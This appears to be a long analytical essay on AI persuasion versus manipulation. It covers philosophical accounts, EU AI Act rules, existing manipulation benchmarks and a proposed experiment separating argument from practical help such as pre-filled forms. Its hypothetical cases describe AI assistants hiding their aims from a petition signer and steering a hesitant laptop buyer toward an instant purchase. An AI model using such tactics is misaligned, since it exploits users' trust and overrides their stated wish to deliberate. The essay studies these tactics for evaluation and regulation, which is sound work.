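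By Susser and colleagues' account, this influence is at least partly hidden, and it could exploit a weakness, her trust in an apparently neutral adviser. Noggle also quotes Alan Strudler, who counts an influence as manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. The AI's influence doesn't meet that condition if she would have signed even after learning the AI's aim. Whether she would have is an empirical question. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues more broadly that we need empirical tests to show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

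Concealing the AI's aim from her seems objectionable whether or not it changed her decision, because she would probably want to know about it. Giving her the same link would have been fine if the AI had been open about its aim.

In the third case, a woman tells a shop's AI assistant that she isn't sure about a €900 laptop and wants to think it over. "Of course," it replies. "I've filled in the order with your saved address and card, so you only need to confirm." The assistant told no lies and set no deadline, so it would score zero on the list of cues. The shop's motive is obvious, so the influence isn't clearly hidden either. But she had asked for time to think, and the assistant made it easier to buy the laptop without taking that time.

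On Noggle's account, whether the assistant's message manipulates the buyer depends on why she clicks. If she has decided that the laptop is worth the money, she has made no mistake, and the message has only saved her some typing. If she still believes that she should wait, but clicks because the button is there, her choice is akratic, meaning that it goes against her own judgment. The message then counts as manipulation because it helped to bring about that mistake.

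The shop could get a rough idea of which is more common by comparing the completed order with a discount. If the order saves her three minutes and she values her time at €20 an hour, it is worth €1 to her. If completed orders sell many more laptops than a €1 discount would, they must do more than save time. Some of the extra sales could be innocent, since many people hate forms or forget to come back, but others could be to people who would have changed their minds while typing in their card number.

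### The legal test in the EU

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm.

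According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban covers a practice only if it meets all of these conditions. To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone.

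Practical help can count as manipulation even if nobody intended it to manipulate. A shop's AI assistant might learn from sales data to complete orders whenever buyers hesitate, and the shop could not defend itself just by showing that it never asked for this behavior.

The ban in Article 5 therefore requires both a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique and actual or likely significant harm. Under the guidelines, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not banned, because it is unlikely to do them significant harm. An assistant that helps someone make a ruinous purchase is also not banned unless it uses one of the three kinds of technique. But the guidelines interpret manipulative techniques broadly, including those that exploit situations in which people are easier to influence. That could cover showing someone a completed order at a weak moment.

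The ban is meant for extreme cases, and breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) recommends starting with bans like this on the most egregious practices, because a general legal right against manipulation risks being too vague and too broad.

There is little enforcement practice to show how the ban applies. It took effect in February 2025, and about a year later no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Amendments in July 2026 left the ban in force, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial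 intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

In the EU, the voter's case would be the easiest of the three. He asked for the plan, and it doesn't impair his decision or harm him. It is also much milder than subliminal techniques, which the European Commission accepts in a language-learning app if the app is open about them and users freely agree.

The petition case might meet some of the conditions. Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion should include an explanation of the AI system's objectives, and the supporter doesn't know what those are. But signing a petition she agrees with exposes her to little more than some unwanted emails, which is hard to describe as significant harm. The Act separately requires chatbots to let people know that they are talking to an AI, but she still wouldn't know the system's objectives.

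The laptop buyer's case probably falls outside the ban too, especially if she can return the laptop for a refund. Under Recital 29 of the Act, lawful, ordinary commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An AI system that offered someone already in debt a completed application for a high-interest loan would be much more likely to break the law. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit a person's economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

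Consumer law is a more likely route for a complaint about the laptop, because it does not require significant harm. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a regulator can act against a misleading or aggressive practice if it is likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise would not have bought. The Digital Services Act also prohibits *dark patterns* on online platforms, which are interface designs that mislead people or push them into actions they may not intend. A button that appears just after someone has asked for time to think might count as one, even if everything written on it is true.

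## Designing an evaluation that separates the two routes

There is no ready-made test for whether a chatbot changes behaviour by filling in people's forms. Most evaluations of AI persuasion and manipulation record what a model writes or what people think after talking to it. A few record what people do, but in the large studies of this kind, people had to complete every step themselves.

### What current evaluations record

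In a text benchmark, researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts and score its replies. Akbulut and colleagues review several, including BeHonest, which measures dishonesty, and DarkBench, which tests for manipulative behaviors such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. Because the replies don't go to real users, a benchmark can show that they are manipulative, but not whether the manipulation works.

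Other researchers replace the person with a second language model. OpenDeception, for example, tests for deception in simulated conversations between AI agents. But simulated users may not behave like real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues simulated policy conversations, the AI persuader used manipulative cues more often than it had with real participants.

Simulated users are even less suited to testing practical help. People may fail to act because a form is tedious or because they forget to come back to it. A language model doesn't face these obstacles, so simulations can't measure how much an assistant helps by removing them.

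Many human studies measure only attitudes. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared frontier models by how far they changed people's views on two policies. On immigration, four models from 2025 raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest estimated effect. This is a good way to compare how well models argue, but it can't detect whether a model makes it easier to act, because participants only give a rating.

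Studies of what people actually do can detect both routes, but only if researchers also measure beliefs and vary how much help people get. Developers' early tests of action were cruder. They checked whether a model could persuade a target to click a link or make a payment, and in some tests the target was another model.

| Type of evaluation | Can it detect changed minds? | Can it detect practical help? |
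|---|---|---|
| Text benchmark | No, only attempts to change them | Only offers of help, if evaluators label them |
| Simulated users | Only if they respond as people would | Hardly, because effort costs them nothing |
| Human study of attitudes | Yes | No |
| Human study of acts | Yes, if researchers also measure beliefs | Yes, if researchers vary the help |

### What safety frameworks ask for

Developers and regulators increasingly need evidence about behaviour. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets *critical capability levels*, thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and says it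 may change substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the level alongside the manipulation studies by Akbulut and colleagues.

The definition, read literally, requires a change in beliefs *and* behaviour, so a model that got millions of people to act without changing what they thought would not meet it. Google could close this gap by replacing "and" with "or". The framework also measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. This suggests testing practical help by comparing an AI assistant with an ordinary web page that offers the same link or form.

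The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter tells providers to assess four risks in every case: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Providers must then judge how likely and severe each risk is, and keep reducing it until it is acceptable.

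Akbulut and colleagues read the Code as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. If they are right, a provider can't meet its obligations just by counting guilt trips in transcripts. The count would leave out practical help, which isn't on the usual list of cues, and what people went on to do.

### Do attitudes predict which persuader gets people to act?

Researchers disagree about whether the persuader that changes attitudes most also changes behaviour most. If it does, evaluators could compare persuaders using attitude ratings, which are much easier to collect than data on real actions.

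O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies that compared two versions of a message, such as one describing what people gain by acting and another describing what they lose by not acting. According to Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, the version that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%). Intentions and behaviour favoured the same version in 102 of 109 comparisons (94%). O'Keefe concludes that measuring intentions is a convenient and accurate way to test messages in advance.

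In 2024, Tappin and Hewitt used O'Keefe's counts as evidence that surveys can identify effective messages even though they rely on self-reports. After the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues, including Tappin and Hewitt, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They warn that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour, and that researchers who compare AI persuaders urgently need to measure what people do.

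It helps to put both results on the same scale. Suppose that, across many messages, effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. If we pick two messages at random, the chance that the same one does better on both outcomes is

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, no better than a coin toss. A correlation of 0.85 gives 82%, which matches a simulation by Tappin and Hewitt. The petition experiments' pooled correlation of about 0.09 gives only 53%.

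Both figures are imprecise. With 60 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for O'Keefe's 82% runs from about 70% to 89%, which corresponds to correlations between roughly 0.6 and 0.95. The petition data are compatible with correlations up to about 0.5, or perhaps 0.7 if we allow for noise in the estimated effects on signing. A true correlation between 0.6 and 0.7 would therefore be consistent with both sets of results, though near the edge of each range.

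O'Keefe's percentages may also be somewhat too high. If the same participants supplied both measures, a group that happened to include more enthusiasts would give higher ratings and act more, whichever message it saw. Conner and Norman report a correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and behaviour. With that correlation, even if two messages were equally effective, the same one would come out ahead on both measures about 60% of the time. For intentions and behaviour, Sheeran and Webb's correlation of 0.53 gives 68%. Both figures are well below O'Keefe's.

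The two sides could also both be right because they compared different things. The petition experiments had little variation in behaviour to predict. In the March study, the strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, while their effects on signing varied much less. Small differences between persuasive messages are normal. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story. The typical difference was a correlation of about 0.10, and the option that did better on average could do worse in a new setting.

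The petition experiments also lacked a separate measure of intention, the better predictor in O'Keefe's data. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether they wished to sign before sending them to the form, but counted only completed signatures.

Most importantly for practical help, O'Keefe compared different ways of composing a message, and a pre-filled form isn't one of them. There is little reason to expect ratings to reflect the form's effect. Evaluators can probably start by measuring intentions when choosing between two arguments, but they have to measure behaviour to find out what happens when an AI does some of the work.

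### A two-by-two experiment

Researchers can separate the two routes by assigning arguments and practical help independently. For example, they could use a petition for electoral reform whose form takes about five minutes and asks for a full address, a constituency and the name of the local member of parliament. A shorter form would leave little work for the AI to save.

1. Ask everyone to rate electoral reform, and to say how long they expect signing to take and how much good they think one signature does. Also ask for the personal details that the form requires.
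2. Randomly assign people to five groups. Everyone talks with the same model about voting systems for about the same length of time.
3. In two of the groups, have the model argue for reform. In the other three, have it explain how voting systems work without taking a side.
4. Give one of the argument groups and one of the neutral groups a form that software has already filled in, so that they only need to check and submit it. Give everyone else a blank form.
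5. In the remaining neutral group, which also gets a blank form, have the model end the chat by asking the person to sign.
6. Record who opens the form, who submits it and how long they take.

Because everyone discusses the same subject, differences in attention to it can't explain the results, as they might in the petition experiments.

The table shows invented signing rates for the four groups whose model never asks for a signature.

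| | Blank form | Form already filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 30% | 36% |
| Arguments for reform | 40% | 51% |

The *main effect* of arguments is their average effect across the two kinds of form:

½ × [(40 − 30) + (51 − 36)] = 12.5 pp.

The main effect of practical help is its average effect across the two kinds of chat:

½ × [(36 − 30) + (51 − 40)] = 8.5 pp.

The *interaction* is the difference between what help adds after arguments and what it adds after a neutral chat:

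(51 − 40) − (36 − 30) = 5 pp.

In this example, arguments and help together raise signing by 21 points. Arguments alone raise it by 10 and help alone by 6. The other 5 points appear only when people get both, so they can't be assigned to either route alone.

Suppose that 35% of the people who were only asked to sign do so. The request then raises signing by 5 percentage points, almost as much as the completed form does. A similar effect could have contributed to every strategy's result in the petition experiments.

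The model should ask for a signature either in all four main groups or in none. Leaving the request out of only the group with a neutral chat and a blank form, though natural, would distort the estimated interaction between arguments and help. If the request added 5 points wherever it appeared, and the effects of arguments and help simply added up, the estimated interaction would be −5 points instead of zero, as if arguments and help made each other less effective.

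An interaction in percentage points can also come from the shape of the bell curve. In the threshold model, if arguments and help each move people a fixed distance towards signing, the rates of 30%, 40% and 36% imply 46.5% for people who get both, an interaction of half a point. Most of the 5 points in the example would therefore need another explanation. But if 5% of people signed without either, and arguments and help each moved everyone by 0.6 standard deviations, the curve alone would produce an interaction of about 8 points. Researchers should therefore decide in advance whether they are testing for extra signatures or for a departure from the threshold model.

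If AI persuaders work mainly by making action easier, a completed form should raise signing a lot even after a neutral chat, and arguments should add little. If they work mainly by changing minds, arguments should raise signing about as much with a blank form as with a completed one. People's ratings of electoral reform are a further check, because a completed form should barely change them.

The experiment would measure the effect of each route when researchers instruct a model to use it, but not which route the model would use without that instruction. To find out, researchers could add a group whose model may argue, offer a plan, fill in the form or do anything else honest to get a signature. A second model could then label what the first one did in each conversation, much as Akbulut and colleagues used a model to find manipulative cues.

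Researchers could use the same labels to check whether the models in the main groups followed their instructions. A model told only to explain voting systems may end up recommending one. Researchers should still analyse all participants in their assigned groups, because dropping conversations where the model didn't follow its instructions would undo the randomisation.

### How many people it takes

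Interactions are expensive to measure. The comparison of two groups involves two uncertain signing rates, while an interaction involves four. Each group therefore needs twice as many people as the earlier formula requires for a difference of the same size between two groups:

n = 4p(1 − p) × 2.8² / δ²,

where δ is the size of the interaction, p is the typical signing rate and 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84, as before. If about 40% of people sign, a 5-point difference between two groups requires about 1,500 people in each. A 5-point interaction requires about 3,000 in each of the four groups, or 12,000 in all. With 1,000 people per group, as in the March petition study, researchers could reliably detect only interactions of almost 9 points.

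Detecting an interaction half as large takes four times as many people, so an interaction of 2.5 points would take about 48,000. Main effects take far fewer people because each uses all four groups. With 12,000 people, researchers could detect a main effect of 2.5 points.

Another 1,500 people each would be enough for the group that is simply asked to sign and the group that gets the completed form on an ordinary web page. That makes 15,000 people, fewer than the number of responses in the two petition experiments. Paying them the £12 an hour that participants in those experiments received would cost £45,000 before fees if each session took 15 minutes. This is a lot for an academic team but very little for a company that trains frontier models.

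### What else to measure

Evaluators should measure attitudes, intentions and actions separately. They should also ask how people rate *signing* the petition, which is the attitude that matters in Ajzen's theory. But asking about intentions may itself change behaviour, a possibility that the 2008 voting experiment couldn't rule out. Researchers could ask a random half of each group about their intentions and check whether being asked affects signing.

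Evaluations should report how many people open the form and give up, since expected effort mainly affects who starts and actual effort affects who finishes.

Evaluators need to split the results by prior support for the petition, because arguments and help may work on different people. If half the participants already support the petition, the 12,000 people in the main groups are enough to detect a 5-point difference between supporters and non-supporters in the effect of arguments or of help. Detecting a 5-point difference between supporters and non-supporters in how arguments and help interact would again take about 48,000 people.

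Harder acts would provide a stronger test, because practical help can save people more effort on them. Researchers could randomly offer each person the chance to sign a petition, write to their member of parliament or attend a public meeting. Offering each person one act is better than offering all three in turn, because some people may feel they have done enough after signing the petition.

Few people will probably take the hardest actions, and effects may depend on the cause people are asked to support. In the September petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive chats added only 2.3 clicks to a fundraising task in which people could make up to 100. The increase was not statistically significant when they excluded the petition on child poverty.

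Delaying the form for some participants would test whether plans help people remember to sign. Half the participants could get the form straight after the chat, and the rest could get it by email two days later. In the delayed group, the model could help a random half decide when to open the email. If 40% of those without this help signed, a planning effect of d = 0.1, typical of the field trials, would add about 4 percentage points. Detecting it would take at least 3,000 people in each group. Researchers should count anyone who never opens the email as not having signed, because excluding them would hide the forgetting that plans are supposed to prevent.

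The web-page group would show whether help from an AI differs from help in general. Its members would read a neutral explanation of voting systems, without a chat, and then get the same completed form. If 36% of them signed, as in the group with a neutral chat and a completed form, the conversation would have added nothing. AI could still matter by preparing forms and letters for millions of people whom no campaign could afford to help individually, but the effect would come from that service rather than from skill in conversation.

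Some weeks later, researchers should ask for ratings again, offer a different act for the same cause and ask whether people are glad they signed. If people who got the completed form regretted signing more often than those who got a blank one, the completed form probably led some of them to sign too quickly. This evidence would matter to philosophers who treat manipulation as causing a mistake, and researchers can't get it by counting cues.

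### Why asking people what moved them is not enough

A cheaper approach would be to run a single persuasive chatbot and ask people afterwards whether signing felt easy or whether they had learned something. Researchers often analyse such answers with *mediation analysis*, which tries to divide an effect into the parts that pass through different states of mind. In its simplest form, it multiplies two estimates:

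effect through a state of mind = a × b.

Here a is how much the chatbot changes the state of mind, and b is how strongly that state goes with acting among people who had the same kind of chat. We can treat a as an effect of the chatbot because random assignment means the groups differ only in the chat. But nobody randomly assigned people to find the form easy, so b may reflect other differences between those who did and those who didn't.

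Suppose 30% of people sign after a neutral chat and 40% sign after talking to a chatbot that only argues for reform. Everyone who signed then rates the form's ease at 6 out of 7, and everyone who didn't rates it at 4. The average rating is 4.6 after the neutral chat and 4.8 after the arguments, so a is 0.2. Each extra point of ease goes with a 50-percentage-point increase in the chance of having signed, so b is 50. Multiplying a by b gives 10 percentage points, which is the whole effect. A researcher using mediation analysis would conclude that the chatbot worked entirely by making signing feel easier, when in this example the arguments persuaded people to sign and signing led them to rate the form as easier.

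Asking the question before people sign would help but wouldn't be enough, because people may expect the form to be easy if they have already decided to sign, and long if they are looking for an excuse not to.

Evaluators can make a related mistake when they use differences between people to choose between persuaders. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* illustrates this with made-up scores for 12 people who each read one of three stories. People who felt more absorbed in their story were more persuaded, with a correlation of 0.90. But the most absorbing story was on average the least persuasive, and the correlation across the three stories was −1.

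People who find a chatbot helpful may sign more often, but a chatbot that more people find helpful won't necessarily get more signatures. The article describes a similar pattern in research on charitable giving. In one study, people who felt more shame had stronger intentions to donate. But when the researcher compared appeals in a second study, the amount of shame they aroused had no detectable link with intentions.

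O'Keefe similarly advises, in an earlier article, defining a type of message by its content rather than its effect on people. For practical help, this means assigning people to a completed form or a blank one, rather than sorting them later by how helped they felt. A completed form may still do more than save effort, because some people may infer from it that everyone expects them to sign. Random assignment would show how the completed form affects signing, but finding out why would require further experiments, such as one in which the form is complete except for one tedious section.

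### Ethics

Akbulut and colleagues point out that an evaluation of harmful manipulation can't actually harm people. They used fictitious charities, funds and supplements, had an ethics committee supervise the work, and ended each session with a video explaining the deception and a compulsory quiz on whether participants had understood it. They also barred participants from leaving the browser window, to stop them from looking up the invented organisations. This made it harder to check the AI's claims, as a cautious person might at home.

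Using real petitions avoids the need to invent organisations, but it sends participants' signatures to real campaign groups. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent and explained the study at the end, but the groups had already received the names. An experiment with 15,000 people could add thousands of signatures to one side of a political dispute, some from people who might not have signed if they had known the chatbot's aim.

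Researchers could hold each signature until they have explained the study, and send it only if the person confirms it. They would count the original decision as the behavioural outcome and the confirmation as a separate result. If 40% of people signed and a quarter of those withdrew, the withdrawals would be useful evidence of how far the effect had depended on concealment. Confirming should take one click in every group, to avoid bringing back some of the effort that the experiment is meant to control.

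### The limits of paid samples

Paying participants buys attention that a campaign may not get elsewhere. It could also make practical help seem either less or more effective than it would be outside the study. Some participants may see a five-minute form as part of the job, so having it filled in for them would make little difference. Others may want to finish quickly and move on to the next paid study, so a completed form would matter more to them than to someone at home.

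Results may not apply to other countries or subjects. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and their results for policy, finance and health did not predict one another well. A developer that tests its assistant only with a petition in the UK therefore learns little about how the assistant might affect investors in India.

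A field trial could remove some of these doubts, as the trial with H&R Block did for college forms. A campaign group could randomly assign its supporters to receive a link to a chatbot that argues, a completed form, both, or neither. The analysis would include everyone who received a link, even the many who ignored it, so the measured effects would be smaller but much closer to what a real campaign could achieve.

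Field trials are too slow and expensive to run for every new model, so evaluators also need to know how well paid studies predict their results. Before the petition experiments, Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for the correlation between messages' effects in surveys and in the field was 0.5, though they considered values from 0.1 to 0.9. They recommend a *parallel megastudy*, which would test the same large set of messages in both settings. With 30 persuasion strategies instead of eight, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. This interval is still wide, but it would rule out a correlation of zero between strategies' effects in paid studies and in the field.
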